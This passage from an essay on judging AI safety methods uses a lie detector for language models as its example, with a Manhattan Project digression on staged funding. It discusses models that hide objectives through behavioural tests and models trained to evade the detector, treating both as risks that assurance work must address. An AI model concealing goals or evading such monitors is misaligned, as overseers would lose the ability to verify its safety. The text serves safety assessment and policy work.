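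Barrett and colleagues found that a seven-part fragment of the case, in which every part had to hold, needed 99.3% confidence in each part to support 95% confidence overall. Meeting the 99.9% threshold would require about 99.99% confidence in each. They expected even 99.3% to be very hard to reach for judgements about the future. Their calculation assumes that the parts are independent and have no backups, so a case with several different arguments for the same claim could support higher overall confidence.

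Putting numbers on the parts is difficult too. Barrett and colleagues had language models act as a panel of experts to estimate the probabilities, which makes the estimates easier to reproduce but not necessarily accurate.

Listing the ways an argument could fail is probably more useful than the final number. Barrett and colleagues call these "defeaters" and recommend that outsiders help find them, because developers have blind spots about their own systems. To decide which to investigate first, a developer considers how likely each defeater is to hold up, how much damage it would do to the argument, and how much work it would take to resolve. A list for the lie detector might look like this:

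| How the argument could fail | What would help settle it |
|---|---|
| The code doesn't do what the paper describes | Outsiders compare the two and rerun the code |
| The test counted role-play or confusion as lying | Test models that answer correctly when given a password |
| Unprompted lies leave a different trace | Models that outsiders have trained to lie |
| The next model represents lies differently | A test on that model before anyone relies on the detector |
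| The next model has learned to evade the detector | Attempts to train a model that evades it, though their failure would prove little |

Researchers know how to check the code and improve the test models, but not how to rule out evasion by a more capable model. That doubt alone could keep the detector below 99.9%.

Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that, for the most serious risks, a laboratory can't replace the detector with more thorough behavioural testing. Behavioural tests can show that a model has a capability, and they are often adequate for measuring bias or robustness, but they can't show that a model has no hidden objective. A model that conceals one throughout the tests produces the same results as a model that never had one. A favourable result is therefore equally likely in either case and doesn't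 change the odds that the model has a hidden objective.

Real concealment may be imperfect. If a deceptive model failed one test in ten and a safe model always passed, ten independent clean tests would multiply the odds that a model is safe by 2.9. Raising those odds from even to 1,000:1 would take 66 such tests, and the laboratory would have to know how often deceptive models fail.

Seth and Sankarapu reviewed 21 laws, guidelines and other governance documents, and concluded that independent evaluators often lack the access needed to obtain the evidence these documents call for. They propose adding three kinds of evidence from inside the model. A probe would predict the behaviour in question, an experiment on the model's activations would identify which components cause it, and a comparison would check that the behaviour emerged during safety training. An independent verifier would try to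 reproduce each result against thresholds fixed in advance and publish the outcome either way.

This remedy depends partly on tools like the lie detector. Seth and Sankarapu cite probes that caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers with a 1% false alarm rate, but a similar claim shrank when Cooney and colleagues corrected a threshold. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that the remedy could replace one weak assurance with another that looks more scientific, and answer that agreement between three kinds of evidence is stronger than any one of them. How much stronger depends on whether the three can fail separately, and all of them could fail together if researchers have misunderstood what they are measuring inside the model.

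They also consider the reply that aviation manages with tests and safety cases, and answer that engineers know much more about how aircraft fail than about how AI systems fail, and that physics limits what an aircraft can do. They would change their view if evaluators began routinely catching hidden objectives before release without looking inside the model. If their own proposal fails, they want governments to ask developers for narrower claims.

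### Waiting for an answer worth having

Waiting for more evidence is useful only if the evidence could change the decision. Another review of the same quality would raise the lie detector's 14% chance to 57% if favourable and lower it to 3.5% if not. Both figures are above the funder's 2% threshold and below the laboratory's 99.9% threshold, so the funder should pay and the laboratory should refuse without waiting for that review.

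A more accurate test would be worth more to the funder. If 95% of sound proposals and 10% of unsound ones passed it, a detector that failed would have a 0.9% chance of being sound, and the funder should stop.

A funder's best option is often the cheapest experiment that could change its decision, even when the idea doesn't deserve a full grant. If a proposal has a 1% chance of being sound, a grant of 1 returns only 0.5 on average. Suppose a pilot study costs 0.1 and passes 80% of sound proposals and 10% of unsound ones. If the funder pays for the full grant only after a pass, the expected cost is about 0.21 and the expected return is 0.40.

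Vannevar Bush, the engineer who directed American war research, faced a similar choice in 1940 and 1941. A small group of physicists, many of them refugees from the Nazis, urged the government to explore an atomic bomb. They knew the subject best but also wanted funding for it. Other scientists doubted that a bomb was practical. Bush's adviser James Conant argued for postponing the project until after the war, according to a remark from September 1941 quoted by the Nuclear Museum (2014).

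Goldberg (1995), a historian, recounts in *Big Science* that in April 1941 Bush decided he had to push ahead with the work or suspend it, and asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice. The physicist Arthur Compton chaired the review, and his *Report of the Uranium Committee*, from May 1941, recommended six months of intensified effort followed by another review, which might find that the work no longer deserved priority. The report listed experiments with their costs and completion dates. For $174,000, Columbia University could find out by about July 1942 whether uranium and carbon would sustain a chain reaction. Nobody could plan the full-scale version, which would cost $500,000 to $1 million, until then.

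The histories only partly support the view that Bush waited for cheap experiments and then decided. Bush thought the report neglected engineering, so he had engineers added to the committee, which gave him much the same advice in July. Days later he received a draft from the British MAUD Committee, which estimated that ten kilograms of uranium-235 would be enough for a bomb and that one could be ready in about two years. The US Department of Energy's *The MAUD Report* credits this draft with turning the American effort around, because it contained a concrete plan by scientists whom Bush, Conant and President Roosevelt respected.

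Bush ordered a third Academy review, partly to check the British results, but he went to Roosevelt on 9 October without waiting for it. According to the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*, Roosevelt approved research and development but reserved the decision on production for himself. The reviewers, whose report arrived on 6 November, agreed that a bomb was feasible. The Columbia experiment wasn't due to finish for another eight months. Bush therefore relied more on getting a second opinion from a separate group and having the money released in stages than on waiting for a decisive experiment.

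Bush's reviewers also had a stake in the outcome. Ernest Lawrence, who had pressed for more uranium research, sat on the Academy's committee. *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the programme, notes that Bush had also made Lawrence an adviser, which quickly brought funding for plutonium work at Lawrence's university. Compton and Lawrence later ran two of the project's three main research centres. The reviewers were right that a bomb was possible, but according to Goldberg, their third review estimated the cost at $133 million and the project spent over $2 billion.

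Bush's problem was easier than a laboratory's in important ways. He was deciding what to fund, and if the bomb had proved impossible, the country would have lost money and the time of scientists who could have worked on other weapons. His experts could directly measure much of what they needed to know, such as whether plutonium undergoes fission, and in July 1945 they tested a bomb in New Mexico. A laboratory has no comparable final test for a lie detector. Bush's example supports staged funding, but it doesn't help much in deciding when to trust a method.

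### When the right answer is none of them

Suppose ten proposals each have an independent 14% chance of being sound. There is then a 22% chance that none of them is sound, and probably a higher chance if the proposals share an assumption. Even if one is sound, the laboratory may not be able to tell which. The laboratory should therefore consider choosing none of them as an option from the start.

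A funder should rarely reject a whole field, because a 2% chance of success is enough to justify a grant. It might do so if every proposal depended on the same doubtful assumption, but then it should consider paying someone to test that assumption. For a laboratory, rejecting every proposal may be normal until there is much better evidence. It can still do some work with AI, because a safety case can be based on the system being too weak to cause serious harm, or on outside controls that would stop it from doing so. Neither requires a method that makes the system trustworthy.

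Refusal still has costs. The proposers of a sound idea may move to other work, and a less careful rival may go ahead.

The threat from rivals lowers the threshold only slightly. Suppose that if the laboratory refuses, there is a 50% chance that a rival will rely on the same method in an equally dangerous system. The expected loss from refusing is then p + 500 × (1 − p), and the threshold falls from 99.9% to 99.8%.

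The argument is stronger if the rival is reckless. Suppose the rival has a 50% chance of deploying a system that has a 20% chance of causing the same catastrophe, and the laboratory could stop the rival by deploying first. Refusing to deploy then carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, so the threshold falls to about 90%. That could justify relying on a method with some remaining doubts, but not on one with a 14% chance of being sound. If deploying first doesn't stop the rival, the world faces both risks.

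People can also misjudge their rivals. Goldberg writes that the Americans built the bomb largely because they believed Germany was working on one and was probably ahead. At about the same time, the Germans decided against an all-out effort. They expected the war to end before a bomb could be ready, and assumed that if they couldn't build one in time, nobody could. Two AI laboratories could similarly both deploy systems that neither trusted, because each feared the other's recklessness.

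Even without a rival, people who run a long competition want it to produce a winner. A funder may lose money it hasn't spent by the end of the year, and a panel that awards nothing may seem to have failed. An executive with a finished model has a release date to meet, and Soares expects regulators to find it socially hard to keep refusing. Funders can reduce this pressure by letting unspent money carry over to the next round. Before ranking proposals, panels can ask every reviewer how likely it is that none of them would work. A laboratory can decide before training a model what it will do if no method is good enough to justify releasing it.

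Written reasons make a refusal easier to defend, and easier to reverse if it was wrong. For the lie detector, the laboratory might record that nobody has tested it on the next model, that its chance of being sound is far below the agreed threshold, and that it will be reconsidered after outsiders have run that test. Unlike a note that the evidence was "not convincing", this record lets the proposers know what to work on and keeps managers from quietly dropping the requirement as the release date approaches.

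Appeals are best suited to factual mistakes, because an appeal that only asks for a kinder judgement gives the proposer another chance to get lucky. Baig and colleagues traced 17% of their researchers' disagreements to someone misreading the proposal, a mistake an applicant could often correct in a paragraph. Someone other than the original reviewer should hear the appeal.

Resubmission carries the same danger, because a proposer who can keep trying may eventually get a weak proposal accepted by luck. Proposers should therefore have to add new evidence or fix a stated flaw before they resubmit, and the new reviewers should see the earlier reviews. A funder can be fairly generous about second attempts, since it would lose only the grant if it made a mistake. A laboratory should accept a method it previously rejected only if the new evidence answers its objection and brings the method above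 the original threshold.
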